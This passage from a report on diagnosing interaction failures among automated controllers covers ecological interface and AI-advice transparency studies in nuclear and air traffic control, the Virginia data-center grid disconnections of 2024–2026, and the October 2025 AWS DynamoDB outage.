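Operators can also use a *system-level display*, which shows how the whole process is behaving, for instance through its balances of mass and energy, rather than the state of each device. The best-known method for designing such displays is ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992. The designer first works out what the process has to achieve and which physical laws it obeys, then draws these relationships so that an operator can see when one no longer holds.

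Conservation of mass means that water entering a tank must either leave it or raise the level. Suppose 500 kilograms of water flow through a tank every second, and a controller adjusts the inlet valve to keep the level steady. The tank springs a leak of 10 kilograms a second. The level begins to drop, the controller opens the valve further, and the level settles again with 510 kilograms a second coming in. No alarm sounds, because the level is normal. It is correct to explain that the controller opened the valve because the level had dropped, but the drop could have had many innocent causes. A mass balance shows 510 kilograms a second entering and 500 leaving by the outlet while the level stays steady, so the other 10 must be going somewhere else.

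An energy balance can similarly expose controllers that work against each other. Suppose a heater runs whenever a tank is below 21 degrees and a cooler runs whenever it is above 20. At 20.5 degrees both run, and the temperature looks fine, but the energy balance shows a lot of heat needlessly entering and leaving the tank. An operator who saw this could switch off the heater or the cooler without knowing either rule. An operator who knew both rules could also find the problem, but would first have to think of comparing them.

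Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested ecological interface displays on six licensed crews from a boiling water reactor, using a simulator of their own plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the six turbine operators.

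The researchers compared three types of display. The traditional ones were computer versions of the plant's wall panels, which are diagrams of pipes, valves and pumps with readings beside them. The advanced ones kept these diagrams and added small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings. The ecological ones included a screen that showed inflows and outflows of mass and energy side by side, along with heat losses and gains. Alarms looked the same in every condition.

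Each crew worked through six scenarios, three with disturbances that the plant's procedures covered and three with disturbances that no procedure could resolve. For the first five to ten minutes of each scenario, before the first alarm, the operators could only monitor the plant and notice that something was developing. They then had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the disturbance. Experts had listed in advance what good performance would look like, and an expert scored each operator from 0 to 3 on every item. The researchers adjusted the scores statistically for how difficult the operators had found the work.

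The ecological displays did markedly better only before the first alarm in scenarios that the procedures did not cover. Otherwise, the three display types performed about equally.

| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures covered the event | Negligible difference | Negligible difference |
| Procedures did not cover the event | Ecological displays better | Negligible difference |

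This pattern, an interaction between display, scenario type and phase, accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02). The type of display had no significant effect when averaged over all scenarios and phases (p = 0.41).

This is the most encouraging result for people worried about interaction failures, because often no procedure covers them, but it is fragile. Each crew used each display in one scenario of each type, so the advantage comes from six short periods of monitoring. The expert scored the operators while watching them and presumably knew which display they were using. Lau and colleagues had predicted an advantage throughout the unanticipated scenarios, but it appeared only at the start.

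They offer two reasons why the ecological displays' advantage disappeared after the first alarm. By then, the operators were partly carrying out solutions they had already planned, which takes less problem-solving. The ecological displays also had the same controls as the traditional ones, so they didn't make it any easier to act on the plant. Both reasons are plausible, but operators have to choose a remedy as well as notice the trouble, and the ecological displays showed no measurable advantage in the phase when operators chose one.

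The experiment also did not compare system-level displays with per-controller explanations. The traditional displays showed the state of each device, such as a valve's position, but not why a controller had changed it. Lau and colleagues found that better information about the process can help when procedures don't cover the situation, and Skraaning and Jamieson found that better information about local controllers can help too. Neither paper compared the two kinds of information, and a control room could provide both.

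### Explaining advice to air traffic controllers

Researchers have also tested explanations of AI advice with air traffic controllers. The usual task is to resolve a conflict, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. An algorithm recommends a solution, such as turning one aircraft 15 degrees to the right, and the air traffic controller accepts it, changes it or finds another.

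A display can show why the algorithm chose that turn, which researchers call agent transparency. It can also show the constraints that the traffic places on any solution, such as the headings that would lead to a conflict. This is called domain transparency and resembles the ecological displays in the reactor experiment. Air traffic controllers can use the constraints to check any solution, including their own, while the algorithm's reasoning only helps them judge the algorithm.

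In *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Berning (2021) took an interface that already showed the constraints on rerouting a flight and added the constraints that guided a path-planning algorithm. In an experiment with ten participants, more transparency significantly improved their understanding of the algorithm's decisions, both self-rated and measured. Participants who saw the algorithm's goal before its physical implications did better on questions about its strategy. The reverse order helped more with predicting its reasons for particular decisions.

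Berning measured understanding directly, which makes the thesis more informative than studies that only ask people whether they understood. But every situation was static, so participants never had to keep up with changing traffic. They also had only one algorithm to learn about. Berning left the question of how best to combine agent and domain transparency to later work.

A larger study, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* by Westin, Borst and colleagues, gave a less favourable result. The researchers tested 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. An AI agent handled routine traffic, detected a conflict between two aircraft and recommended a new heading. At the lowest level of transparency, the screen showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would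 cause a conflict. The highest level added text explaining the solution, including how far apart the agent aimed to keep the aircraft.

The researchers also varied whether the advice imitated the individual, imitated the group or ignored human preferences to optimize the result. They measured acceptance of the advice, agreement with it, its similarity to the person's own solution, understanding, workload, response time and how much the person changed the distance between the aircraft.

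Transparency had no significant main effect on any of them, and the data leaned slightly towards a negative effect. Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanations made it easier to disagree. Someone who learns that the agent's target separation is 7.7 nautical miles can compare it with the distance they normally use. In one scenario, at the highest level of transparency, the median change to the distance was 0 among people whose habits were close to the optimized advice and 2.57 nautical miles among those with different habits.

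If that is right, the explanations were useful in a way that would count as a failure on most of the measures. An explanation should make people more willing to accept good advice and less willing to accept bad advice, so a change in average acceptance means little by itself. Westin and colleagues make this point and add that in air traffic control people can reasonably disagree about which solution is best. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers would have to include advice that was definitely wrong and count how often people caught it.

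### What heat maps do

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared a recommendation alone with the same kind of recommendation plus a heat map. The 21 participants were 11 experienced controllers, most of them now instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training in Toulouse. The algorithm generated many possible sets of trajectories, kept and recombined the best ones, and recommended the best result.

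Their heat map coloured the airspace by the trajectories that the algorithm had tried, with green for safe changes of course and red for ones that brought aircraft within 7 nautical miles of each other. Where green and red overlapped, an aircraft could pass through if the other one turned far enough. The map therefore contained information about how one aircraft's options depended on another's, which a saliency map, as a ranking of inputs, would leave out.

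With the heat map, participants were more willing to use the tool (p = 0.048) and had a lower score on an index of mental workload based on brain activity (p = 0.034). Both p-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the sample was small. Most of the variation in the workload index came from differences between people, and only about 1.6 percent came from the heat map. The heat map did not significantly change how much participants thought the tool would improve their work (p = 0.62).

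In interviews, however, the experienced participants ultimately favoured the plain recommendation. They worried that the map would clutter the screen, hide critical information and hold their attention too long. Participants thought the map suited training and planning better than live traffic. Some, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the algorithm proposed something else. That doubt would be useful if the algorithm were right, but the study did not measure whether participants' final solutions were safer.

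Explanations that rank a model's inputs have also been criticized. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier European project that used three such methods to explain predictions of take-off delays. (ATCO is the profession's abbreviation for an air traffic controller.) Participants preferred one of the three but criticized all of them because the factors shown had too little operational relevance, a problem that a better chart would not have fixed.

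### When air traffic controllers want an explanation

Fennedy and colleagues argue that researchers usually assume people need explanations and then test a design. They instead interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers from four countries. Each participant imagined that an AI system had recommended a solution to a conflict in a busy sector, the block of airspace that one team manages. The researchers then asked whether participants would need an explanation for each of 11 goals they might have, and had them rank the goals by importance.

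| Goal | Wanted an explanation | Median rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 | 9.25 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 | 9.5 |
| Checking whether the advice would disrupt another sector | 4 of 8 | 3.5 |
| Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1 of 8, and 2 more on demand | 3.25 |

The participants most consistently wanted explanations for paperwork and for talking to supervisors, which they considered the least important goals. Time was one reason. Two participants who wanted explanations for learning from the AI or for comparing similar cases said they needed them mainly after the operation. When the advice matched their own judgment, seven of the eight did not want an explanation. The differences in rank were not statistically significant (p = 0.098), as expected with so few people, and the participants were responding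 to an imagined situation.

Avoiding disruption in another sector is the goal most closely related to interaction failures. A sensible solution in one sector can send an aircraft into the path of traffic in the next, where another person or algorithm is planning separately. One participant worried that the AI's advice could solve the immediate problem but create new ones within two or three minutes. An explanation would help with this only if the algorithm had considered the neighbouring sector. Otherwise, even with a sound and complete explanation of the advice, the air traffic controller would have to find out about the other traffic some other way.

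Explanations after the event are more useful to an accident investigator than to an operator who has to stop a failure in progress. For live traffic, several participants proposed a compromise, such as a "Why?" button that brings up a short text or highlights the relevant aircraft on the radar screen. This would reduce clutter, but an operator has to suspect a particular AI controller before pressing its button, and in an interaction failure every AI controller may look normal.

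### No direct test of diagnosis across several controllers

Most of the air traffic studies measured whether people accepted one system's advice, how hard they had to work, or how well they understood it. Other recent experiments have measured performance more directly. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, and that letting them choose the level of transparency was no better than a fixed setting. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommended decision.

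The second result is discouraging for diagnosis. In an interaction failure, each controller's recommendation may be contributing to the problem, and there may be no recommendation for the system as a whole. The operator would then have only the additional information, which did not help on its own. But that experiment did not test diagnosis of an interaction, so the result may not carry over.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether explanations of several controllers help licensed operators diagnose a failure in how those controllers interact. Some user studies cover explanations for several learned agents, but not in a nuclear or air traffic control room. For trained operators, the good results for local devices may extend to interactions, especially among those who know their plant well, or the benefit may disappear when no single device is at fault.

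For a direct test, researchers could program a simulator so that two or three AI controllers, each working correctly, caused a disturbance together. All crews would have ordinary displays. One group would also get explanations of every AI controller involved, a second would get a system-level display, a third would get both, and a fourth would get neither. Researchers would mainly measure whether each crew named the right combination of causes, how long it took, and whether the remedy worked. They would also run scenarios with one broken AI controller to see whether the explanations helped only with that simpler problem.

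The difficulty is finding enough crews. Suppose half the crews with ordinary displays reached the right diagnosis, and explanations raised this to three quarters. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this large improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers comparing separate groups would need about 58 crews in each. Lau and colleagues had six in total. They needed fewer crews because every crew used every display, but an interaction can surprise a crew only once, so testing interactions this way would require a new and equally difficult failure for each display.

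## Data centers that left the Virginia grid together, 2024 to 2026

On the evening of July 10, 2024, data centers in northern Virginia stopped drawing about 1,500 megawatts (MW) from the grid and switched to their own backup power. Controllers inside the data centers made the switch, not the utility, and most of the loss came from one simple rule. These controllers used no AI. The data centers' owners knew how their controls worked, but grid operators did not expect the controls' combined effect.

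### Six dips in 82 seconds

The fullest account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops the grid's reliability standards. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrestor, a device that protects against voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Circuit breakers at both ends of the line opened, as they should. Many short circuits clear by themselves, so breakers usually test the line by closing again after a pause, a process called automatic reclosing.

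Each end of this line made three attempts to reconnect. The failed arrestor was still there, so every attempt brought back the short circuit and pulled down the voltage in the surrounding area. Both ends made their first attempt at the same moment, and the other four attempts came one at a time. Including the original fault, the voltage dipped six times, to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length (milliseconds) | Dips within the past minute |
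|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

The voltage was low for about a third of a second in total, but roughly 1,260 MW of data center load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

With so much less demand, the grid's frequency rose from its standard 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above nominal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. NERC judged that neither rise was dangerous this time. Planners had long prepared for suddenly losing a large power plant, but not this much demand.

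### What the backup controls do

A data center protects its computers with uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which take over the moment the grid voltage drops. Some sites have large units of 2 to 5 MW each, and others put a small unit of 3 to 4 kW in every server rack. Both kinds usually run on batteries that last through a short disturbance or until a backup generator starts. When the grid voltage returns to normal, the UPS automatically switches the load back to the grid, so the grid loses it only briefly.

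A third design stores energy in a spinning flywheel and uses a clutch to connect a diesel engine. It does not return to the grid quickly after a dip, and a person typically has to transfer the load back.

Some battery-based sites also count disturbances. If the controller detects a set number of dips within a set time, typically three within one minute, it switches the site to backup power until someone reconnects it manually. The Energy Systems Integration Group, an engineering association, calls this the "three strikes rule" in *Integrating Large Loads Performance Requirements*. The rule is reasonable for a single building, because several dips in quick succession may be the start of a longer outage.

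On July 10 the count reached three at the third dip, less than 16 seconds after the first. NERC attributed most of the loss to the interaction between this counting rule and the line's reclosing sequence. Both worked as intended, but changing either one would have avoided the problem. The count never went above four in any minute, so a site with a threshold of five would not have transferred under this rule. If every reclosing attempt after the second dip had come 45 seconds later, no site would have counted three dips in a minute, although the line would have taken longer to test.

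### How one threshold adds up

The 1,500 MW came off the grid at 60 points and 25 substations, according to the law firm Willkie's briefing *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). The average per point was 25 MW, which on its own would have little effect on a large grid.

Suppose 50 sites draw 25 MW each and all use the three-in-a-minute rule. The rule removes no load at the second dip and 50 × 25 = 1,250 MW at the third. If 10 sites had a threshold of three, 10 had four and 30 had five, the same six dips would remove 250 MW at the third dip, 250 MW at the fourth, and nothing after that.

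A planner who treated the sites as independent would badly underestimate the risk of many leaving at once. If each of 50 sites has a 1 percent chance of leaving the grid in a given hour, and they act independently, the chance that ten or more leave in the same hour is less than one in ten billion. If they all respond to the same dips with the same rule, all 50 leave together in one hour out of a hundred, though any single site's record looks the same as it would if the sites were independent.

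In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services electrical engineer writing in a personal capacity, argues that such similarity is common because companies copied reference designs from one campus to the next. He also thinks no individual setting was wrong. Moving to batteries costs a data center almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers is expensive, so each owner has good reason to set the controls cautiously.

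### Who could see what

Staff at a data center could look up their own rule and watch the voltage at their own connection. They would have seen the switch to backup power as a success, since the computers kept running. Savalia notes that the sites' event logs likewise contain nothing that looks like a problem. But the staff could not see their neighbors' settings. They might not have known the line's reclosing sequence either, since Savalia asks utilities to start publishing it.

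The grid's operators could see the breakers, the voltage and the falling load, but not the counters inside the data centers.

A controller can therefore be easy to explain without anyone having explained it to the person who needs to understand it. The counting rule is about as easy to explain as a controller can be, and an engineer could have described it to a grid operator in a minute. Better explanation software at the data centers would not have helped if its output had stayed there. Of the three requirements for diagnosing an interaction failure, the grid's operators lacked the most basic one, an explanation of each controller involved.

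Knowing the rule that night would probably not have let operators prevent the loss, because they had less than 16 seconds between the first dip and the third. They also did not need it to bring the voltage down, since switching off capacitor banks works whatever caused the rise. But with the rule, they would have known that the missing load was not about to return by itself. That matters because a sudden return of this much demand can also cause trouble, although it did not on this occasion.

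The rule would have been much more useful to a planner months earlier, who could have predicted the loss by checking whether the reclosing schedule would cause three disturbances.

### How investigators found the cause

The strongest evidence for per-controller explanations is the investigation itself, in which NERC learned why the load had left by talking with data center owners about how their controls worked. Grid measurements could show that most of the load left at the third dip, but not why it left then. The second dip lasted 66 milliseconds and the third 58, so a control that counts dips fits better than a simple limit on how long a site tolerates low voltage.

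The investigators had to compare the owners' explanations with the times of the reclosing attempts. From the timing alone, they could at best have guessed that a counter was involved. They diagnosed an interaction failure using accounts of individual controllers, but under much easier conditions than an operator has. NERC published the diagnosis six months after the event.

The review gives typical values for the rule but doesn't list the sites that use it. An operator could learn from it that some data centers leave the grid after three dips in a minute, but not how many megawatts would leave after a fault on a particular line.

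### The events of February 2025 and July 2026

On February 17, 2025, about 1,500 MW of load in Dominion Energy's part of Virginia suddenly transferred to backup power. *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, published on PJM Inside Lines, the news site of the organization that coordinates the largest US grid, describes it as similar to the 2024 event. The transfer came only 40 days after NERC published its review, when owners had hardly had time to change anything, so it is weak evidence of whether publication worked.

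The July 22, 2026 incident is a fairer test. At 7:56 that morning, a conductor on another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. The breakers again cleared the fault correctly and tried to reclose. This time about 3,800 MW of data center load transferred to backup power, the largest such event PJM has experienced.

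The preliminary findings of PJM and Dominion appear in Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). Dominion's timeline puts an initial loss of 2,970 MW at 7:56:33, some 24 seconds after the line first opened. The grid's voltage then rose because so much demand had gone, and the high voltage caused more data centers to leave. Dominion recorded that further loss, of 1,099 MW, at 7:57:40. (The two figures add up to 4,069 MW, more than either organization's total, and the preliminary findings do not reconcile them.)

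PJM says the transfer was "likely due to voltage ride-through performance", meaning how well the data centers' equipment stays connected through a voltage disturbance. Neither PJM nor Dominion mentions a counting rule. The load left after repeated reclosing attempts, as in 2024, which would fit a counting rule, but a site with a low tolerance for dips and no counter would also leave during such a sequence. The load came back within 30 minutes instead of hours, which could mean different controls or quicker staff.

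The later departures are a clearer example of an interaction failure than anything in 2024, because one group of data centers raised the voltage by leaving, which caused another group to leave. An explanation of why a controller in the later group transferred could correctly give the high voltage as the reason, but it could not include the departures that had raised the voltage. An operator with that explanation would still need to know how one site's demand affects another's voltage. They would also have had about 67 seconds to use it. Two reactors, which lower voltage, came into service 85 and 135 seconds after the later group left.

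### What publishing the rule changed

The publication of NERC's 2024 findings may have helped investigators diagnose the 2026 event. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that the cause was still unknown on the day of the event. Fifteen days later, PJM and Dominion gave a preliminary explanation in a presentation that refers to NERC's findings. By then, investigators knew to look at the data centers' controls. The 15 days aren't quite comparable to NERC's six months, though, because NERC's document was a finished review.

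Publication was clearly not enough to prevent these events. NERC addressed its advice mainly to the companies that run and plan the grid. Those companies could not adjust a UPS inside a customer's building, and the customers who could had little reason to. Data centers, cryptocurrency mines and similar facilities, which the industry calls computational loads, were not subject to NERC's reliability standards.

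The official response was slow as well. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) lists a task force in October 2024, a white paper in July 2025, an alert that September and a preliminary guideline in November. In May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert and asked grid planners to collect UPS settings and reconnection times from data centers. Responses were due on August 3, twelve days after the July event. Six days before the event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission in the US, ordered NERC to write binding standards (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The people who needed the explanations were therefore only starting to receive them when the largest loss occurred.

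The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees the repetition as a sign that regulators and utilities have not done enough. That seems right, but the growth from 1,500 to 3,800 MW does not rule out that some owners made changes, because the number of data centers also grew in those two years. The load that left in 2026 equaled about 60 percent of the combined peak demand of northern Virginia's two main data center clusters, so some sites may have stayed connected. Without a count of settings before and after the review, nobody can separate its effect from that of the building boom.

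### Ride-through standards

The main proposed remedy is a ride-through standard, which requires equipment to stay connected through voltage disturbances of a given depth and length. It changes what the controllers do, so operators have fewer unexpected events to explain.

The draft that PJM (2026) circulated in September covers computing sites of at least 50 MW on high-voltage connections. When voltage falls below half its normal level, a site must stay connected for at least a quarter of a second. All six dips in 2024 were much shorter than that, lasting at most 66 milliseconds. After the voltage recovers, the site must return to 90 percent of its earlier consumption within two seconds. A site must also stay connected indefinitely when voltage is up to 10 percent above normal, and for one second when it is between 10 and 20 percent above.

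Limits on the depth and length of dips would not stop a counter from triggering a transfer, because it responds to how many occur. PJM therefore proposed to ban transfers based solely on the number of dips. Equipment that cannot work without a counter would have to last through at least six dips in 90 seconds. The 2024 fault produced six in 82 seconds, so the exception barely covers the event that prompted it, and a longer reclosing sequence could still trip a compliant site.

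Local requirements differ on how many voltage disturbances a data center must ride through. Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, report that Dominion asks large customers to ride through at least six reclosing attempts, while American Electric Power, also in PJM's territory, asks for at least two consecutive voltage excursions. The rule behind the 2024 loss, which disconnects a data center on the third dip, could satisfy American Electric Power's requirement because the data center rides through the first two.

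Manufacturers are changing their equipment too. At a NERC (2026) conference, the UPS maker Eaton presented controls that keep its units connected to the grid as much as possible. If voltage drops to between 15 and 50 percent of normal, the battery supplies the load, but the unit does not formally switch to battery operation and can return quickly if the voltage recovers within 1.5 seconds. The 2024 dips would fall in that range.

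Riding through a disturbance lets it reach further into the building. Savalia expects that some existing equipment cannot ride through and that other sites will need design changes that take years. He also wants utilities to publish their reclosing practices, because data center operators cannot coordinate their controls with a reclosing sequence they don't know. NERC advised utilities to consider the possible loss of load when they configure reclosing. If a data center owner and a utility exchanged this information, they could fix the 2024 problem without waiting for a standard.

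PJM filed its proposal with FERC on November 16, 2026. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) says the requirements would take effect on January 16, 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM says the rules would have mitigated the July event if data centers had followed them. That is plausible, since keeping the first group connected would also have prevented the high voltage that disconnected the rest, but PJM has an interest in the claim. Texas adopted a similar rule in July 2026 but exempted many sites that were already operating or had signed agreements by November 2025. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted a separate proposal to FERC in November. Its first phase was not meant to set minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027.

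Planners can also prepare without knowing any site's rule. Savalia describes guidance from ERCOT, the Texas grid organization, for studies in which a data center's settings are in doubt. Under this guidance, planners assume that the site disconnects if voltage stays below 75 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it does not reconnect during the simulation. For Virginia in 2024, this assumption would have predicted a large loss at the first dip instead of the third, which would have warned planners of the danger despite the wrong timing. But it also treats every undocumented site as fragile, including sites that would have stayed connected. If owners demonstrate how a site actually behaves, planners model it that way, which gives owners a reason to explain their controls to planners.

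## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Part of Amazon's cloud failed on the night of October 19, 2025. The programs involved followed fixed rules and used no AI. Amazon had written them, so its engineers could see those rules, whereas grid operators in Virginia could not see the rules inside the data centers. Several of the people who built the programs joined the emergency call.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. The outage in its largest region, northern Virginia, lasted about fourteen and a half hours. *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (Chan, 2025) lists Signal, Roblox and Fortnite among the other services affected. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, released three days later, describes a failure in a database called DynamoDB and the further failures it caused.

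### How DynamoDB's addresses stay current

Computers on the internet find one another by numerical address. The Domain Name System (DNS), which CU Boulder (2025) compares to a phone book, translates names into those addresses. A program that looks up a name and gets no address cannot connect, even if the service behind the name is working.

In each region, DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers that spread incoming traffic over its servers. Their capacity changes constantly, so AWS uses two kinds of program to keep the DNS entries current. A planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan for which of them should receive traffic and in what proportion. An enactor then applies the plan by changing the DNS entries.

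AWS runs three enactors in separate locations, so updates continue if one fails. They do not communicate, but a lock allows only one to change a given entry at a time. Before an enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. Afterward, it deletes plans that are much older.

### An old plan and a clean-up

The outage began with a race condition, an error that occurs only when programs happen to act in a particular order. Suppose one enactor set out to apply plan 110, confirmed that the plan was the newest, and then had to wait for the lock. In a talk that December, transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained that the enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row and paused after each attempt, so it fell far behind.

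Meanwhile, the planner kept producing plans, and a second enactor applied plan 145. The first enactor finally got the lock and wrote plan 110 over it, relying on an outdated check. At about the same time, the second enactor began its clean-up and deleted plan 110 because it was very old. But plan 110 was now the active plan, so deleting it removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

The enactors should have repaired this by applying the next plan. However, each update had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that staff could go back to it. That plan no longer existed, and the code could not handle a missing plan, so every further update failed.

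Accurate explanations of these actions would have looked like this:

| Program | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Wrote new plans | Capacity or traffic had changed |
| First enactor | Applied plan 110 | The plan was newer than the last one applied, according to its check |
| Second enactor | Deleted plan 110 | The plan was much older than plan 145, which it had just applied |
| Every enactor, afterwards | Failed to apply new plans | The plan it had to save a pointer to was missing |

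The first three reasons are sensible. The fault was in the timing. The first enactor's check was stale when that enactor wrote the plan, and the deletion came before any enactor had replaced that plan. If another enactor had applied plan 146 first, deleting plan 110 would have been harmless.

An explanation that included the time of the check would have been more useful, but an engineer would also have needed the second enactor's records to learn that it had since applied a newer plan. All three enactors did the same job, so knowing their rules was easier than reconstructing the order of events.

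The last row differs from the others because the failure to handle a missing plan was a flaw in a single program. Howard says that without this flaw the outage would still have been very large, but AWS would have recovered very quickly. An explanation of why one enactor could not update the entries would have pointed directly to the flaw that prolonged the outage.

### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

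In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely Orosz suggests that one enactor getting well ahead of another seems easy to foresee. Howard answers that the designers did consider an enactor installing an old plan, which is normally harmless because a newer one soon replaces it, but they had not imagined a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete.

After the outage, the team built a formal model, a mathematical description of the system that lets software search for sequences of events that break a rule. The original design turned out to be correct, but small changes to the code over the years had introduced the race. An engineer who relied on the design documents to explain the enactors would therefore have had a clear, plausible explanation that no longer matched the code AWS was running.

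Lorin Hochstein (2025), on his blog Surfing Complexity, identifies five mechanisms that contributed to the outage: the duplicate enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer. Engineers had added each to make the system more reliable or easier to reason about. This is close to Perrow's complaint about safety features, although Hochstein thinks all five were good design decisions.

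### How long the diagnosis took

The outage began at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Gavin McCullagh, an AWS engineer who worked on it throughout, described the response in Orosz's *How AWS deals with a major outage* (2025). More than 100 services had problems. A smaller network fault had started by chance within the same minute, and at 11:54 PM an automated triage system suggested that the network was the cause. This sent the engineers after the wrong problem, though the suggestion was reasonable because a network fault can easily cause trouble in a database. At 12:26 AM they realized that there was a larger problem and split into two calls.

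At 12:31 AM, a standard lookup tool showed that DynamoDB's DNS entries were wrong. AWS's summary says that engineers had identified the DNS state as the source by 12:38 AM, 50 minutes after the outage began. (An earlier AWS statement, reported in The Nation Thailand's *AWS restores services after overnight DNS failure in US-EAST-1 region* (2025), gave the time as 12:26 AM.)

Too much information caused some of the delay. Howard says hundreds of alarms went off for the responsible team alone. One pointed directly at the cause, but the team took 15 minutes to find it among the rest. The plans also had long machine-generated names instead of numbers like 110 and 145, so tired people found them hard to compare.

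At 1:15 AM, the engineers forced working addresses into the DNS of AWS's internal network, which brought some internal services and repair tools back online. By 2:25 AM, they had also restored the public DNS entries.

The summary doesn't include when anyone understood the race condition, but Howard's talk narrows it down. At 5:38 AM, AWS finished switching off the planner and enactors in every region because engineers knew that the race condition existed and could occur in any of them, though they did not yet know exactly what it was. By October 22, they had fixed it and validated the fix.

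Seven DynamoDB engineers, with more than 50 years at Amazon between them, had joined the call. Nearly six hours into the outage, engineers with access to the code and the people who wrote it had still not worked out the interaction. This suggests that knowing each controller well is not enough for a quick diagnosis, but it isn't a clean test because the engineers were busy restoring service. They had done that by 2:25 AM without knowing the exact race condition.

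Some of the confusion about when the engineers found the cause comes from different uses of the term "root cause." Howard says the team understood the "root cause" by 12:38 AM, meaning the bad DNS entries. In InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, the cloud specialist Yan Cui calls the DNS failure the first symptom and the race condition the root cause. The engineers diagnosed the missing addresses well enough that night to choose a remedy, but they needed to understand the race condition to prevent a repeat.

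### The server manager's queue

Restoring the addresses set off a second failure, in the service that rents out virtual machines. A program that AWS calls the DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical servers that host them. It holds a lease on each server, a temporary record that it manages that server, and renews the lease by checking in with the server every few minutes. Those checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

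When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the manager began renewing the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added work to the queue. AWS describes the result as "congestive collapse", in which the manager was busy but made no progress.

Suppose, for example, that the manager handles 100 requests a minute and a request is useless after five minutes. If 1,000 requests arrive at once, each for a different server, the manager completes 500 in time and the other 500 expire. It queues new requests for the remaining 500 servers, but spends the next five minutes on the expired requests ahead of them. By then the new requests have expired too, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If someone empties the queue and resubmits the 500 requests, the manager finishes them all in five minutes.

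The explanation for any single action would have been that an attempt timed out, so the manager queued another. This rule works well when timeouts are rare. A system-level display can make the problem easier to see by comparing the number of attempts with the number of leases renewed. Customers meanwhile got a message about "insufficient capacity", which was correct in that too few servers had a lease, though the servers themselves were still there.

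AWS had no established recovery procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies cautiously to avoid making things worse. At 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and began to restart selected hosts that ran the manager, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease again.

### Health checks that removed healthy machines

The delay in the second failure caused the third. A separate program sends each new virtual machine the network settings it needs to communicate. The delay left this program with a large backlog, so new machines started without a working network connection.

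AWS's load balancers rely on a health-check system that regularly tests machines and removes any that fail. It began testing new machines before their settings had fully arrived. They failed one check and passed the next, so the system kept removing them and putting them back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered automatic failovers that took capacity out of whole groups of data centers. Some applications no longer had enough healthy machines to handle their traffic.

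Customers saw connection errors from 5:30 AM. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and engineers stopped it at 9:36 AM by switching off the automatic failovers. They switched them on again at 2:09 PM. By then, AWS had traced the network trouble to the system that monitors load balancers, according to public updates reported by SiliconANGLE (2025).

If an engineer had asked why a particular machine was out of service, the accurate answer would have been that it had failed its health check. That answer would have directed the engineer's attention to a machine that had nothing wrong with it. The indicator light at Three Mile Island misled operators in a similar way.

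Understanding the race between the enactors would not have helped with either of the later failures. DynamoDB's addresses were correct by then, and the engineers had to work out interactions between other programs. In a tightly coupled system, operators may have to diagnose several interactions in one night.

### Acting before the cause is understood

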